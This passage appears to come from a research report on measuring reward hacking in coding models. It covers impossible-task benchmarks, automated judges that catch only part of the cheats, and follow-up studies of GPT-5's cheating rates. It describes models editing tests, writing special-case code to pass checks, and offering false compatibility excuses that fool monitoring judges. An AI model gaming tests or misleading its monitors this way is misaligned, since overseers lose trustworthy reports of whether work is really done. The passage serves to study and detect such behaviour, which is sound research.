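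The benchmark also provides known cheats for testing automated judges. Two Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42–65% on the larger software tasks. They sometimes accepted an excuse, such as the claim that code contradicting the task was there for compatibility with older versions. Xiaomi's auditing agents can inspect more evidence and may do better. But if they missed half of the hacks, a confirmed rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 4%.

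Researchers corrected and extended this work in 2026. *It's Just a Small Weapon* excluded 54 of 348 one-off software tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken. Some didn't compile, for example. The original rates may therefore be too low. If GPT-5 never passed a broken task, its 76% rate would rise to about 90% when only sound tasks are counted. *Hodoscope* (2026) compared GPT-5's actions on the original and impossible software tasks and automatically found groups of actions specific to the impossible ones, including editing tests and writing special-case code. Comparing actions before and after training in the same way could help a designer find exploits without knowing in advance what to look for. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the measurement of cheating beyond coding to areas such as mathematical research and office work.

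Impossible tasks, like the hacking rate in *Countdown-Code*, miss programs that special-case only some of the tests, so they are best suited to checking a model trained with the binary reward. For a model trained on the pass rate, a better measure is how often its programs pass the altered test itself. A correct program never passes that test, but a program that always returns the same value can pass it by luck, so the rate after training is meaningful only when compared with the rate before.
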